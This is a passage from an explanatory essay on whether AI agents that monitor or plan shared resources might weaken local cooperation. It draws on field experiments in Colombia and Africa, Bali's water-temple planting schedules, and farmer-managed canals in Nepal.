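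Cardenas and colleagues conclude that the regulation made players more selfish, because players' choices moved closer to those that would have earned them the most, given what the rest of the group chose. In the four failing groups, the gap shrank to 0.39 months. But the fine also changes which choice is most profitable. When the other seven players spend 34 months in total, the most profitable reply is 8 months without the fine and 5 with it. A player who chose 5 months throughout would look restrained before the quota and purely selfish afterwards. The fall in earnings is better evidence of crowding out than this measure.

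How successful the quota looks also depends on the period examined. Over all nine rounds, the quota groups earned 449 points, more than before the quota and not far below the groups that talked. They also gathered slightly less firewood than those groups. The quota would therefore have looked like a success after the first season.

These figures allow a rough version of the fishery calculation. A quota that works yields 641 points and one that fails yields 296. The quota is therefore worth trying if its chance of failure is below 69% when compared with the 403 points players earned before, or below 50% when compared with the 470 they earned with talking. Four of the five groups failed, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%, so five groups are too few to show whether the quota is worth trying. There was also no comparison group that continued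 without talking or a quota, which would have shown what would have happened anyway.

### How much monitoring compliance would take

The simplest response to the failure is to enforce the quota properly. If all the other players keep to 1 month, a player who moves from 1 month to 2 earns 688 points instead of 645, a gain of 43. With a 1/16 chance of a 100-point fine, the expected penalty was only 6.25 points, far less than the gain. To deter a selfish player at the same fine, the chance of an audit has to be about 0.43, nearly seven times the actual chance. Each further month brings a slightly smaller gain, so an audit rate that deters the first extra month deters the rest as well.

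An inspector would have to check three or four of the eight players every round, instead of one player every other round. In a region of scattered villages and bad roads, those checks might cost more than the forest and the water are worth. The alternative is to leave the audits as they are and raise the fine to nearly 690 points per extra month, which is more than an honest player earns in the whole round. Ostrom found that lasting institutions punish first offences far more lightly.

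Cheap monitoring by an AI agent changes this trade-off. If sensors check everybody every round, a fine of just over 43 points is enough to deter breaches. If the monitor catches 95% of breaches and wrongly accuses 5% of honest players, the fine only has to rise to about 48 points. Honest players then lose an average of 2.4 points a round, though they may resent being wrongly accused more than losing the points.

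So an agent could probably get people to comply with the quota using fines they can afford. But a village also relies on people restraining themselves in ways that no sensor monitors. Whether close monitoring would preserve that restraint depends on why the villagers' cooperation declined.

### Why restraint might give way

One explanation, which Cardenas and colleagues attribute to the economist Axel Ostmann, is that outside control shifts responsibility to the regulator. On this account, once an agency takes charge of the forest, villagers see looking after it as the agency's job and breaking the rule as only outwitting an official.

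Another explanation is that control signals distrust. Rodríguez-Sickert, Guzmán and Cárdenas (2007), in *Institutions influence preferences*, cite an experiment in which one player worked on behalf of another, who could set a minimum level of effort. People worked harder when the other player set no minimum. A quota with inspections may similarly offend villagers who had been limiting their use of a resource voluntarily.

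Alternatively, people may learn that others cheat. Many are conditional cooperators, who limit what they take as long as most others do. In the firewood game, the organisers announced the group's total after every round. If everyone had complied, the total would have been 8 months, so when it was 20, every honest player knew that somebody was breaking the rule and probably going unpunished.

These explanations predict different patterns. Offence at being distrusted should reduce compliance immediately, but the villagers complied well at first and less later. That fits better with villagers learning that others were cheating, although the novelty of the rule could have masked some resentment. If learning is the cause, hiding the group's total should slow the decline. If shifted responsibility is the cause, players should comply better with a quota they chose themselves than with an identical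 one from the government. Researchers can separate the effect of the fine from that of the rule by announcing a quota without a penalty.

Rodríguez-Sickert and colleagues came close to running two of these tests, in a game with 64 groups of five Colombian villagers. Each player took between 1 and 8 tokens from a common pool in each of 20 rounds. Taking 1 was best for the group, but a selfish player would do best by taking 8. After round 10, each player in some groups had a one-in-five chance of being inspected, with either a low fine (50 points per extra token) or a high one (175). The researchers imposed the fine on some groups and let others vote on it. In both cases they first explained why a fine was in the players' interest.

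| | Average tokens taken | Selfish prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No fine | 4.6 | 8 |
| Low fine | 2.7 | 6 |
| High fine | 2.3 | 1 |
| Fine proposed but voted down | 3.7 | 8 |

In this experiment, a weak outside rule strengthened cooperation, and the improvement lasted for all ten remaining rounds. Imposed fines and voted fines worked equally well, which is evidence against shifted responsibility as the main cause. Groups that voted the fine down also took much less at first, perhaps because the explanation alone had persuaded them, but their restraint didn't last. In most of these groups, cooperation held for some rounds and then stopped abruptly, as one would expect of conditional cooperators who have seen others take too much. The comparison is imperfect because groups that reject a fine may differ from groups that accept one.

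Rodríguez-Sickert and colleagues fitted a model in which changing the rules can change what people care about. Players are either selfish, unconditional cooperators who feel guilty about any breach, or conditional cooperators whose guilt fades when others break the rule. In the model, 88% of players were selfish before any fine, and about 20% were once a fine applied. In groups that had rejected the fine, only 2% were selfish, but 67% were conditional cooperators, so a few breaches could make cooperation collapse. Under the low fine, 57% cooperated unconditionally. A small penalty seems to reassure people that cheats do not always get away with it, so they no longer feel the need to retaliate by cheating.

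The model also shows slight crowding out, as fewer players cooperated under a fine than after rejecting one. The researchers suggest that paying, or risking, a fine relieves some people of guilt. They compare this with day-care centres in Haifa that began to fine parents for collecting children late. Lateness more than doubled, apparently because parents treated the fine as a price. Unlike the villagers, who learned the best choice from the researchers' explanation, the parents already knew that they should be on time. But guilt relief always occurred alongside other effects in the Colombian game, and the estimate of its size depends on the model.

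Weak fines therefore failed in one Colombian game and worked in another. The low fine that worked was somewhat stricter, with an expected penalty of 31% of the gain from a first breach, compared with about 15% in the firewood game. Smaller groups and the researchers' explanation may also have helped. Of these differences, an AI agent could copy the explanation most easily.

### Three fishing regions and three different answers

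People in most communities already talk to each other, so the useful comparison is between talk alone and talk with an outside rule. Velez, Murphy and Stranlund (2006), in *Centralized and Decentralized Management of Local Common Pool Resources*, made this comparison with 300 people in three fishing regions of Colombia. Groups of five first played ten rounds with no rule and no talk. They then played ten more with talk alone, with a quota of 1 unit and a low or medium fine, or with both talk and a quota. Each player had a 10% chance of an inspection.

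In the rounds with no rule, the average catch was 4.84 units and did not differ significantly between the regions. The figures below are the estimated reductions from that level.

| Region | Talk | Low fine | Low fine and talk | Medium fine | Medium fine and talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caribbean coast | 1.82 | 0.69 | 3.28 | 1.61 | 1.17 |
| Magdalena River | 2.28 | 1.88 | 1.54 | 2.12 | 2.63 |
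| Pacific coast | 0.98 | 3.47 | 2.81 | 2.05 | 2.83 |

Every rule reduced the catch compared with having no rule. But when players could talk, adding a rule reduced the catch in only three of the six cases: the low fine on the Caribbean coast and both fines on the Pacific. It made no clear difference in one case and increased the catch in two. Severity does not explain the pattern. The low fine took about 3% of what a player gained from a first breach, too little to matter to a selfish player, yet on the Pacific coast it produced the largest reduction in the study.

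Velez and colleagues tentatively attribute the results to what people were used to. On the Pacific coast, the state fisheries agency is active and fishers generally agree that the shrimp fishery needs regulation. Along the Magdalena, the agency is remote, and a local fishermen's association makes and enforces its own rules. This may be why outside rules helped on the Pacific coast and talk worked well along the Magdalena. The Caribbean results do not fit this explanation neatly. Each figure in the table also comes from only four groups, so a single unusual group, like the one that kept to the firewood quota, could shift a figure considerably.

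*Socio-ecological explanations for crowding-out effects from economic field experiments in southern Africa* (Vollan, 2008) reports similar results from farming communities in Namibia and South Africa, using a game about a shared resource and a test of trust. How much outside intervention crowded out voluntary cooperation depended on whether it was controlling or supportive, how far participants could decide for themselves, and how much people in the society trusted each other. Controlling rules did more damage where trust was high, presumably because there was more voluntary restraint to lose. If this holds generally, an agent that overrides local institutions could do the most harm in the villages where those institutions work best.

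### Payments seem to do little lasting harm

Researchers have studied payments for conservation much more than imposed quotas. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Steimanis and two co-authors, 2025) is the first meta-analysis of field games on these payments, covering 44,540 decisions by 2,894 resource users. On average, payments increased conservation while they lasted and did not reduce it after they ended. According to Monash University's summary of the 16 experiments, *Do financial rewards improve conservation behaviours or undermine them?*, payments had the largest effect on people who had been conserving least. Many of the experiments were short, so they may not reflect how a payment scheme works over many years.

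Individual studies mostly agree. Moros, Vélez and colleagues (2023), in *Temporary PES do not crowd out and may crowd in*, found that temporary payments did not weaken forest conservation in a Colombian field game and may have strengthened it. Vorlaufer, Engel and colleagues (2023), in *Payments for ecosystem services did not crowd out pro-environmental behavior*, found that a real payment scheme in Uganda did no long-term damage to such behavior.

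Payments may affect cooperation differently from quotas, because people can usually turn a payment down and an offer of money arouses less suspicion than an inspection. Hoenow, Bensch and Kirk (2026), in *Introducing and Terminating Monetary Incentives in Non-Regenerating Forests*, therefore tested a fee alongside rewards, with 518 farmers in 25 Namibian villages. The farmers played a game in which they decided whether to clear parcels of a forest that did not grow back. Some groups never had an incentive. The others played four rounds without one, four with a reward or a fee, and four more without.

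In the groups offered incentives, clearing fell when the incentives began and rose when they ended, though not to its original level. Clearing also fell in the groups without incentives, so these changes alone don't show that the incentives worked or had a lasting benefit. Compared with the groups without incentives, neither the immediate effects nor the later ones were statistically significant.

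The firewood experiment had no such comparison, so some of the change under its quota might have happened without it. That part was probably small, because in Rodríguez-Sickert and colleagues' game, the groups that never faced a fine stayed at around 4.5 tokens for all 20 rounds.

Hoenow and colleagues found few other experiments on penalties in conservation. One, from Tanzania, reported that people conserved more after the penalties ended. Together, these results suggest that payments are unlikely to do lasting harm, but the evidence on quotas that an agent imposes and polices is thinner and more divided.

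### Restraint that no sensor covers

Even if an agent gets every farmer to follow the water roster, the village still needs people to clear silt from the canal, repair a neighbour's bank after a flood and use firewood sparingly. Cardenas and colleagues raise the possibility that a rule on one activity could weaken cooperation on another, such as the disposal of household waste. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* similarly warns that incentives often encourage a helpful activity but may draw people away from others.

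A study in rural Senegal comes closest to measuring whether rules imposed from outside weaken cooperation. In *Do private incentives crowd out public good donations?* (Lancker, Iyer and colleagues, 2025), 2,058 people played two donation games with real money. In one game, donors received a private benefit that grew with the donation, but only up to a threshold. People who would have given more than the threshold anyway had no financial reason to give less, yet they gave 13% less, on average, when the incentive was present.

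The drop was largest among the most generous donors, especially when the game with the incentive came second. People who happen to give a lot in one game tend to give less in another, whatever the incentive, but this would happen in either order, so it cannot explain the difference between the two. The result suggests that an incentive does more harm when it is introduced after people have been giving freely.

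An enforced minimum may work in a similar way. Suppose that 10 of 20 farmers spend one day a year cleaning the canal and the other 10 spend four, for a total of 50 days. An agent then enforces a minimum of two days. If those who gave four days cut their work by 13%, the total still rises to about 55 days. But if only 5 farmers had given one day and 15 had given four, the total would fall from 65 days to about 62. These figures are invented, and people may respond differently to a requirement than to a reward. Still, a minimum is riskier where most people already exceed it.

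*Motivation crowding in environmental protection* (d'Adda, 2011) reports a similar difference between people in Bolivia, in a study that used prompts instead of money or rules. D'Adda gave 78 residents of two villages a sum of money and invited them to donate part of it to pay for trees beside the local water source. On average, they gave about two-fifths. Prompts about socially approved behaviour increased giving among individualistic people but had less effect on those who were active in community life. Outside encouragement seems to add most when people have little motivation of their own to cooperate.

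Near-certain detection would remove one suspected cause of crowding out, because honest farmers would no longer see cheats go unpunished. It would not restore a sense of responsibility, and it might make farmers feel more distrusted, since a camera at every gate is harder to ignore than an official who visits twice a year. An agent could therefore get every farmer to follow the roster and still leave the village with fewer volunteers. This danger is modest if learning about cheats is the main cause of crowding out, as the timing in the firewood game suggests, but better monitoring would increase it if distrust matters more.

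A direct test would give each group two tasks and monitor only one of the tasks. None of the experiments above did that. A village could run a crude version by counting how many people turn up to clean the canal for a few years before and after it installs the sensors. Comparing its counts with those from a neighbouring village without sensors would help separate the sensors' effect from that of a bad harvest or an ageing population.

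### When outside rules and local cooperation reinforce each other

Outside enforcement seems to work best when it backs a rule that people already regard as their own. In Chile's coastal fisheries, for example, a fishers' union works with scientific consultants on a plan for its stretch of seabed. If the state approves the plan, the union gets exclusive fishing rights there, and the national fisheries service regularly enforces the plan.

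In *Shifting strategies*, a small exploratory study, Hidalgo, Gelcich and colleagues (2025) had 85 fishers from that coast play a shared-resource game with and without weak outside enforcement of a limit. Some fishers belonged to unions that managed their areas well, some to unions that managed them badly, and some to no union. The enforcement helped signal the norm and kept cooperation from eroding. How people played could explain the groups' different real-life records only in the rounds with enforcement. This suggests that an outside penalty works partly through norms a group already has, which would help explain why the same fine worked so well on Colombia's Pacific coast and so poorly in some other places.

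Enforcement aimed at outsiders may avoid distrust altogether, because it does not treat members as suspects. In *Co-enforcement of Common Pool Resources to Deter Encroachment* (Chávez, Murphy and Stranlund, 2021), Chilean fishers could pay for monitoring to keep poachers out, while an outside authority set the penalty. An AI agent would have a similar role if it watched the boundary of a fishing ground and left the members to watch each other.

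A limit also has to leave people enough to live on. Vallino (2014), in *The Tragedy of the Park*, simulated 100 loggers whose concern for the forest changed with their earnings and the state of the trees. Rules imposed by an outside body could weaken that concern. The rules worked best when they gave the loggers sufficient access to the forest and were adequately enforced. Because the loggers were programmed to adjust their values, the simulation can show how outside rules might weaken concern for the forest but not how often this happens.

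Vallino also compares two real forests in Madagascar. At Analavelona, a community that made and enforced its own rules protected the forest and improved its living standards. At Zombitse, the state imposed rules, enforced them poorly, and achieved neither. The forests differ in both who made the rules and how well they were enforced, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

Fair enforcement may matter as much as the size of the fine. Rodríguez-Sickert and colleagues warn that a small fine might stop working if some people were immune to it. On a canal, this could happen by accident if the agent's sensors covered the tail-end gates but not the older ones at the head. Tail-end farmers would then pay fines for breaches that their neighbours commit freely. They would learn that others can break the rule without penalty, which seems to be what undermined the firewood quota.

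If an agent has to enforce a rule, the evidence favours using the village's own, explaining the reason for it, keeping fines small and applying them to everyone. Publishing the overall compliance rate would help when it is high, because it reassures conditional cooperators, but could speed up a collapse when it is low. Monitoring alone modestly reduced use in the six-country trials, so an agent should also consider whether it needs fines at all.

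In the Colombian games with fines, the researchers set each quota at the true optimum, which favoured the outside regulator. A real planner may get the rule itself wrong, as Indonesian officials did when they told Balinese rice farmers how often to plant.

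## Whether outside planners know enough to improve on local rules

Balinese rice farmers used to agree with their neighbours on when to plant. In the 1970s the Indonesian state told them to plant as often as possible instead, and within a few years pests were destroying much of the crop. The planners had not accounted for how the shared planting dates kept pests under control. In Nepal, government engineers built better dams, but the dams changed which farmers depended on each other, and less water reached the far end of the canals. An AI agent with good enough data might avoid the planners' mistake in Bali but still make the engineers' mistake in Nepal.

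### How Balinese farmers chose their planting dates

On Bali, farmers water their rice terraces from small weirs, low dams that divert a river into canals. Farmers who share a water source belong to a *subak*, an association that agrees on schedules, maintains the canals and punishes members who break its rules. A subak typically has 50 to 400 farmers, according to *Re-examining balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection*.

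Neighbouring subaks coordinate through water temples. *Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback* (Lansing and Miller, 2004) describes the Manuaba weir on the Petanu river, which supplies ten subaks totalling 350 hectares. Once a year, representatives of all ten meet at a temple and decide on a cropping pattern.

The farmers have to balance the risk of water shortages against the risk of pests. Rice needs the most water at the start of a planting cycle, when the dry fields have to soak through, so if everyone plants together, the farmers downstream may run short. But if farmers plant at different times, there is always young rice growing nearby, and rats, insects and plant diseases can move from one field to the next. When a large enough area lies fallow at the same time, the pests have nothing to eat and most of them die. Lansing and Miller report pest losses of around 1% where farmers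 synchronise their harvests, compared with over 50% where they crop continually.

### The order to plant more often

In the early 1970s, Indonesia needed more rice for a growing population, and plant breeders had developed varieties that ripened faster and yielded more. On the advice of consultants from the Asian Development Bank, the government required Balinese farmers to grow the new rice two or three times a year. By 1977, the new rice covered 70% of the terraces in south-central Bali. The temples went on holding ceremonies, but they no longer set the planting dates.

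Harvests rose at first, but within two years local officials were reporting "chaos in water scheduling" and "explosions of pest populations" (Lansing, Thurner and colleagues, 2017, *Adaptive self-organization of Bali's ancient rice terraces*). Plant breeders responded to each pest with a new rice variety. One resisted the brown planthopper, an insect that had been destroying the crop, but soon proved vulnerable to the tungro virus. Its replacement resisted tungro but not a fungal disease. Output fell sharply between 1982 and 1985, and some areas lost nearly their entire crop.

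When farmers asked for the temple schedules back, officials rebuked them for religious conservatism, according to the US National Science Foundation's *SBE Nuggets*, which puts the cost of the modernisation scheme at $54 million. (The foundation also funded some of Lansing's research.) In 1985, the public works department in Tabanan, Bali's largest rice-growing district, blamed the pests on continuous planting and the loss of a coordinated schedule. Harvests began to recover when farmers went back to planting together, and the development bank's final evaluation later acknowledged this.

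A rough calculation shows how the plan could look so good beforehand. Suppose each crop would yield 1 unit if there were no pests. Two synchronised crops a year, with 1% losses, yield 1.98. A planner who assumed losses would stay at 1% would expect 2.97 from three crops, an increase of half. At 50% losses, three crops yield only 1.5. Three crops yield more than the original two only if pests take less than 34%, and nobody could have known whether losses would stay below that level without asking what the fallow period was for.

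The planners were partly right. *Old Ways Restored after 'Experts' Fail*, a 1994 *Boston Globe* article, describes simulations in which the temple schedule gave the best results with both the traditional rice and the new varieties. So the state could have offered farmers the new seed and left the planting dates to them.

Outside planners knew about the subak. *The Balinese Subak* notes that Dutch colonial engineers had considered it as a model for irrigation on Java. But until the mid-1980s official reports mentioned the water temples only as a "rice cult", and an engineer who read that a cult set the planting dates would have had little reason to include those dates in a model.

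### A game with two farmers

Planting at the same time helps the farmers as a group because it reduces pest damage. Lansing and Miller use a small game to show that pests also give an upstream farmer, who can take water first, a reason to cooperate with a neighbour downstream.

Each farmer chooses one of two planting dates. A full harvest is worth 1. If both choose the same date, there is too little water and the downstream farmer loses a share δ of the harvest. If they choose different dates, there is enough water, but pests move between the fields and each farmer loses a share ρ. Suppose δ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.3.

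| | Upstream farmer | Downstream farmer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same date | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Different dates | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Each picks a date at random | 0.85 | 0.6 | 1.45 |

The upstream farmer always wants to plant on the same date as the downstream farmer, who always wants a different date, so whatever dates they settle on, one of them would gain by switching. The only Nash equilibrium is for each to pick a date at random with equal odds, which yields an average total of 1.45.

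A planner who knew all this would order both farmers to plant on the same date. The total would rise by 0.05, but the downstream farmer, who was already worse off, would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. That farmer would also have a lasting reason to disobey, because switching dates would bring in 0.7.

The upstream farmer can remove that reason by giving up some water. If both plant on the same date and the upstream farmer bears a share α of the water loss, the upstream farmer harvests 1 − 0.5α and the downstream farmer harvests 1 − 0.5(1 − α). Neither gains by switching dates as long as both harvests are at least 0.7, which requires α to be between 40% and 60%. With an even split, each harvests 0.75. No one then has to enforce the common date, because either farmer would harvest less by switching.

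But one farmer might refuse a deal that would hold once made. If the alternative is picking dates at random, the upstream farmer expects 0.85 and does better to refuse an even split. If the downstream farmer can instead wait to see when the upstream farmer floods the field and then choose the other date, both get 0.7 without a deal, and an even split benefits both. The second case is probably more realistic, since real farmers can see each other's fields. An outsider who knew the two loss rates but not who moves first could not tell whether an even split would help or hurt the upstream farmer.

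When pests do at least as much damage as water shortage, both farmers want to plant on the same date and only need somebody to choose it. Lansing and Miller suggest that the temples chose it, which would explain how they could coordinate planting without any power to punish.

In the game, outside help can also reduce the total harvest. Suppose staggered planting causes pest losses of 0.6, and the farmers plant together, harvesting 1.5 between them. A new pesticide then cuts the losses from staggered planting to 0.4. The downstream farmer now worries more about water shortage than pests, so the agreement to plant together breaks down and the expected total falls to 1.35. The upstream farmer's expected harvest drops from 1 to 0.8, while the downstream farmer's rises slightly, from 0.5 to 0.55. An adviser who assumed that the farmers would keep planting together would not have expected the pesticide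 to do any harm.

A model with two farmers and two planting dates is much simpler than a Balinese watershed, but surveys fit its basic idea. In 1998, researchers asked 150 farmers in ten subaks whether pests or water shortages were worse. In subaks directly upstream of another, most farmers worried more about pests, while those in the subaks below them worried more about water. At inter-subak meetings, the heads of upstream subaks were also more willing to synchronise planting when they feared a pest outbreak.

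### From two farmers to 172 subaks

Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer had already built a much more detailed simulation, covering 172 subaks on two rivers. It calculates rainfall, river flow, crop growth and the spread of pests, and its predictions for two harvests in 1989 correlated with the actual yields at about 0.90. At the end of each simulated year, every subak compares its harvest with those of its four nearest neighbours and copies the schedule of the most successful. Within ten simulated years, without any central plan, the subaks settled into blocks that planted together and matched the pattern under the real temples. When Lansing and Miller set pest damage very low, little coordination appeared.

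Lansing and Kremer also compared seven ways of organising the watershed, from one schedule for everybody to a separate schedule for each subak. Coordination at the scale of the temples did best, but a modern optimiser might well find a better arrangement. Even if each subak had only four schedules to choose from, there would be more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, and the comparison covered only seven arrangements. The simulation shows that the old schedule was good and the mandated one was bad, but not how much the old one could be improved.

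A simpler model by Lansing and colleagues makes it easier to see why the best arrangement lies between the extremes. It has 10,000 farms on a square grid and four possible schedules. Each farm's harvest is

5 − a/(0.1 + f) − bw,

where f is the share of nearby farms on the same schedule and w is the share of all farms on it. The second term is the loss to pests, which falls as more neighbours plant together. The last term is the loss from water shortage, which rises as more farms in the whole region do. With a = 0.5 and b = 9.6, values from one of their simulations, the formula gives the following harvests.

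| Arrangement | Loss to pests | Loss from water shortage | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every farm picks a schedule at random | 1.43 | 2.40 | 1.17 |
| Four large blocks, each with its own schedule | 0.45 | 2.40 | 2.15 |
| One schedule for all | 0.45 | 9.60 | none |

Farmers want to match their neighbours and differ from people farther away. In the simulation, farms that copied their most successful neighbour formed irregular blocks and came close to the highest harvest within about ten planting cycles, or five years. Copying the majority of neighbours worked nearly as well, but copying a random neighbour did worse.

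Lansing and colleagues then compared the simulated blocks with satellite images of six rice-growing regions. In both, block sizes followed the same statistical pattern, with many small blocks and a few very large ones. This is modest support because, as they acknowledge, such patterns arise in nature for many reasons, and the match appears only when pests and water shortage are in a particular balance.

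Simple local rules are also less certain to find a good schedule than some descriptions imply. The Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, quotes Lansing as saying that in repeated simulations it was almost impossible for a temple network not to emerge. Janssen (2007), in *Coordination in Irrigation Systems*, reran the original model of the 172 subaks under other assumptions and found that the result depended on how pests behave and how farmers decide. Janssen's test seems the better guide to places other than Bali, where pest behaviour and farmers' decision-making are not known in advance.

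The lesson from Bali also depends on geography. When a weir empties a river on the island's porous volcanic slopes, groundwater refills it within a kilometre or two, so small groups of subaks can solve their problems separately. On a desert river, upstream farmers can harm people far downstream, and farmers who copy their neighbours would have no reason to take that harm into account.

### The dispute over who ran the water

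Several specialists on Bali dispute Lansing's claim that farmers organised a whole watershed without a ruler, a claim that partly explains his account's popularity. In *Dams and Dynasty, and the Colonial Transformation of Balinese Irrigation Management*, Schulte Nordholt (2010) uses archives and fieldwork to argue that large-scale irrigation in the former kingdom of Mengwi depended largely on its dynasty. In *The precolonial balinese state reconsidered*, Hauser-Schäublin (2003) contends that the democratic picture was possible only through a selective reading of the sources.

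Palm-leaf manuscripts from Batur, the temple at the top of the hierarchy, support some of these doubts. Hauser-Schäublin (2011), in *Land Donations and the Gift of Water*, uses them to show that the temple was one of the largest landowners in late precolonial Bali and claimed about half the yield of its fields. Villages that failed to deliver for three years in a row feared that the priests would refuse them holy water. Powerful kings exploited subaks and founded new ones to open up land, and some attacked enemies by diverting a river away from their fields or breaking a dam above them. But subaks in a dispute often asked the king to intervene, and he would then issue a written schedule of who could use the water and when.

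Lansing has replied that a well-travelled nineteenth-century missionary recorded kings taxing irrigated land, but not managing the water. Each account may be true of a different kingdom or period. Royal and local control can also overlap. *I am just borrowing water* (Lorenzen, 2006) describes formal and informal institutions in Balinese irrigation as interdependent even now.

*Comment on Lansing/de Vet's paper* (Hauser-Schäublin, 2012) summarises a separate objection about pests from the anthropologist Andrew Vayda. He pointed out that the two main insect pests of the 1980s had been much less of a threat before the new rice arrived, so controlling them can hardly have been the original purpose of the temple schedules. He also accused Lansing of confirmation bias for ruling out other explanations of the outbreaks from the start.

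Vayda's objection has force because the government introduced new varieties, fertiliser, pesticides and planting dates in the same few years, and pesticides kill the spiders and wasps that eat planthoppers. The recovery is hard to explain for the same reason, since Indonesia banned 57 pesticides from rice fields in 1986, at about the time when farmers were returning to the old schedules. Lansing accepts that the spraying killed predators, but replies that colonial officials had already reported plagues of rats, and that his surveys in the 1990s found fewer of every kind of rice pest where subaks left their fields fallow together. Work on Java suggests that scale matters. Synchronised planting controlled pests over areas of 10 to 100 hectares, but not over thousands of hectares with long fallow periods, where the predators recovered too late.

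Shared fallow periods probably do control pests on Bali, but nobody can say how much of the collapse came from losing them. The historical dispute affects some arguments about AI agents more than others. If a king imposed the schedule and a temple enforced it, the schedule has a weaker claim to respect as the farmers' own decision. It could still contain knowledge that a planner lacks, because the rats would have starved no matter who set the dates.

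### Farmer-run and government-run canals in Nepal

Bali is a single case, and several groups of researchers have interpreted it in conflicting ways. Nepal allows a comparison across many canals. Farmers built and run most of the country's irrigation systems, while a government department runs others, which are usually better engineered. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues spent more than a decade collecting data on both kinds.

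Ostrom's keynote speech, *How Farmer Managed Irrigation Systems Build Social Capital*, compares 183 irrigation systems run by farmers with 48 run by an agency. Adequate water arrived predictably at the tail end of 53% of the farmer-run systems and 11% of the agency-run ones. The farmer-run canals were also in better condition for their type, and their users grew more crops a year on the same land.

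Other differences between the two groups of canals could explain the gap. Government systems tend to be larger, and long canals are harder to run. A Ford Foundation official raised this early on and paid for the researchers to add larger farmer-run systems and smaller government ones. The gap remained after this addition and after they controlled for slope and other physical features.

Failed systems are a harder problem for the comparison, because farmers may have abandoned bad canals before any researcher arrived, whereas a ministry keeps records of its failures. A rough calculation suggests that this cannot explain the whole gap. About 97 of the 183 farmer-run systems served their tail ends well. For the farmers' success rate to fall to the agency's 11%, about 700 failed systems would have to be missing from the data. The agency's figure rests on only about five successes, so its true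 rate could be as high as 23%, but even then around 240 failures would have to be missing.

Other kinds of selection are harder to rule out. Farmers probably built first where water was easy to divert and neighbours already got on, which would have left the difficult sites to the government. Statistical controls for slope don't account for trust between villages. *Self-Governance in Farmer-Managed Irrigation Systems in Nepal* (Regmi, 2008) reports an earlier comparison by Wai Fung Lam in which farmers on self-run canals trusted each other nearly twice as much as those on agency canals. That trust could be a result of running a canal together or the reason they were able to do so.

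In Nepal's Dang district, five farmer-run irrigation systems supplied five villages adequately. A project with American funding then replaced them with a single system, which had a permanent dam and cement-lined canals. The irrigation department appointed a new users' committee that included none of the five systems' water managers. Afterwards, Regmi notes, only three of the five villages received water consistently. Differences between sites cannot explain the change, because the land and the people were the same, although this project was not chosen as an example at random.

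Farmer-run canals vary widely. Ostrom stressed that some had failed completely and others had broken down after long success. Even when water reaches the tail end of a canal, some people there may not receive it, because caste and gender can affect who does.

### Why concrete dams hurt and lined canals helped

Among the Nepalese systems, those with modern headworks (the structure that diverts the river into the canal) performed worse than those with temporary dams of stone, mud and wood. But systems with fully lined canals, also a modern improvement, performed well, which suggests that modern engineering is not harmful in itself.

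Ostrom's explanation starts with the labour of rebuilding temporary dams, which floods damage every year. The farmers near the head of the canal are too few to do this alone, so they need the tail-end farmers, who can refuse to help unless they get a fair share of the water. All of them therefore have to meet before the season and agree on both the work and the water. A concrete dam needs little repair, so the head-end farmers can manage without the others, and in the dry season they soak their own fields before letting any water past.

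This can turn a good investment into a bad one, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that a canal has 20 farms at the head and 20 at the tail, and that rebuilding its dam takes 200 days of work a year. The head-end farmers can spare 6 days each, or 120 in total, so they need 80 more from the tail. A concrete dam reduces the work to 30 days, and an engineer records a saving of 170 days. But the head-end farmers no longer need the tail's help, so they keep the dry-season water for themselves. Each tail-end farm loses a crop worth 30 days of work, and each head-end farm gains the equivalent of 10 days. The net crop loss is worth 400 days, so even with the 170 days of labour saved, the village is 230 days worse off.

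Lining a canal does not affect bargaining in this way, because the farmers still need each other to rebuild the dam. Lining stops water from seeping into the ground, so more reaches the tail, but it cannot make up for a settlement that ignores some users. The new canals in Dang were lined, and two villages still lost their reliable supply.

Later evidence supports part of this explanation. Among 232 farmer-run systems in the same database, those with permanent headworks had lower trust between farmers, as Ostrom's account predicts, but their maintenance was not clearly worse. Systems with lined canals had both higher trust and better maintenance. These are correlations, so they can't show that permanent headworks caused the lower trust.

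Many farming families in Nepal went hungry for three to five months every year. Ostrom thought that replacing the country's mud dams with concrete headworks could raise harvests if the builders first established who held which water rights and helped the farmers keep managing the system. The department had instead built canals and assumed that the users would work out the sharing for themselves.

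### Mistakes that better data would prevent

An AI agent could avoid some of these errors. Regmi describes officials with small budgets and few staff who wrote simple, uniform rules for farmers with very different crops, and then often failed to enforce them. Software could easily draw up a separate schedule for each field. It could also account for conditions that make a well-run community look badly run. In Chitwan, in southern Nepal, farmers on rivers that flow from east to west have a gentle slope and water for most of the year. Farmers on north–south rivers face floods, landslides and long dry spells, and they have smaller harvests even though they follow their rules more closely. An agent that judged rules by harvests alone would try to reform the villages where farmers follow the rules more closely.

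The pest problem on Bali could also be calculated, since Lansing and Kremer did so with 1980s computers. But while farmers planted together, pests took only about 1% of the crop. A model trained on those harvests, however many, would have underestimated the damage pests can do, because the rule was preventing it. To estimate the harm a rule prevents, an agent needs evidence from places or years in which the rule lapsed.

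Asking people is often quicker. Lansing went to Bali to study the history of its temples, but according to the 1994 article, the farmers he interviewed preferred to talk about how the temples had once scheduled their water. The farmers did not need a theory of pest ecology to tell an outsider which variable to look at.

Small trials are better for comparing known risks than for discovering unknown ones. Harvests rose at first under the government's mandate, so a trial of one or two seasons would probably have looked successful. A trial on a single field could also mislead, because the fallow land around it would still be starving the pests. An agent that proposes a trial has to choose a large enough area and a long enough period for the suspected harm to appear, so it needs some idea of the harm beforehand.

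Once the researchers had a working model, Lansing and volunteer programmers began adapting it, with money from the United Nations' food agency, so that farmers and agricultural advisers could try out new varieties of rice within the old system. The researchers did not use the model to run the watershed. Farmers and officials attended an early demonstration in a subak's pavilion. The outsiders' knowledge was valuable there, and the farmers still made the final decision on when to plant.

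### Mistakes that come from changing who needs whom

Before a dam was built in Nepal, the tail-end farmers' labour was worth a share of the water, and any survey would have recorded a fair division. The dam then removed the reason for sharing the water fairly. The trouble came from this change rather than from a missing fact about water. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a similar point about economic policy, arguing that patterns in past data can vanish when a policy changes, because people change their behaviour in response.

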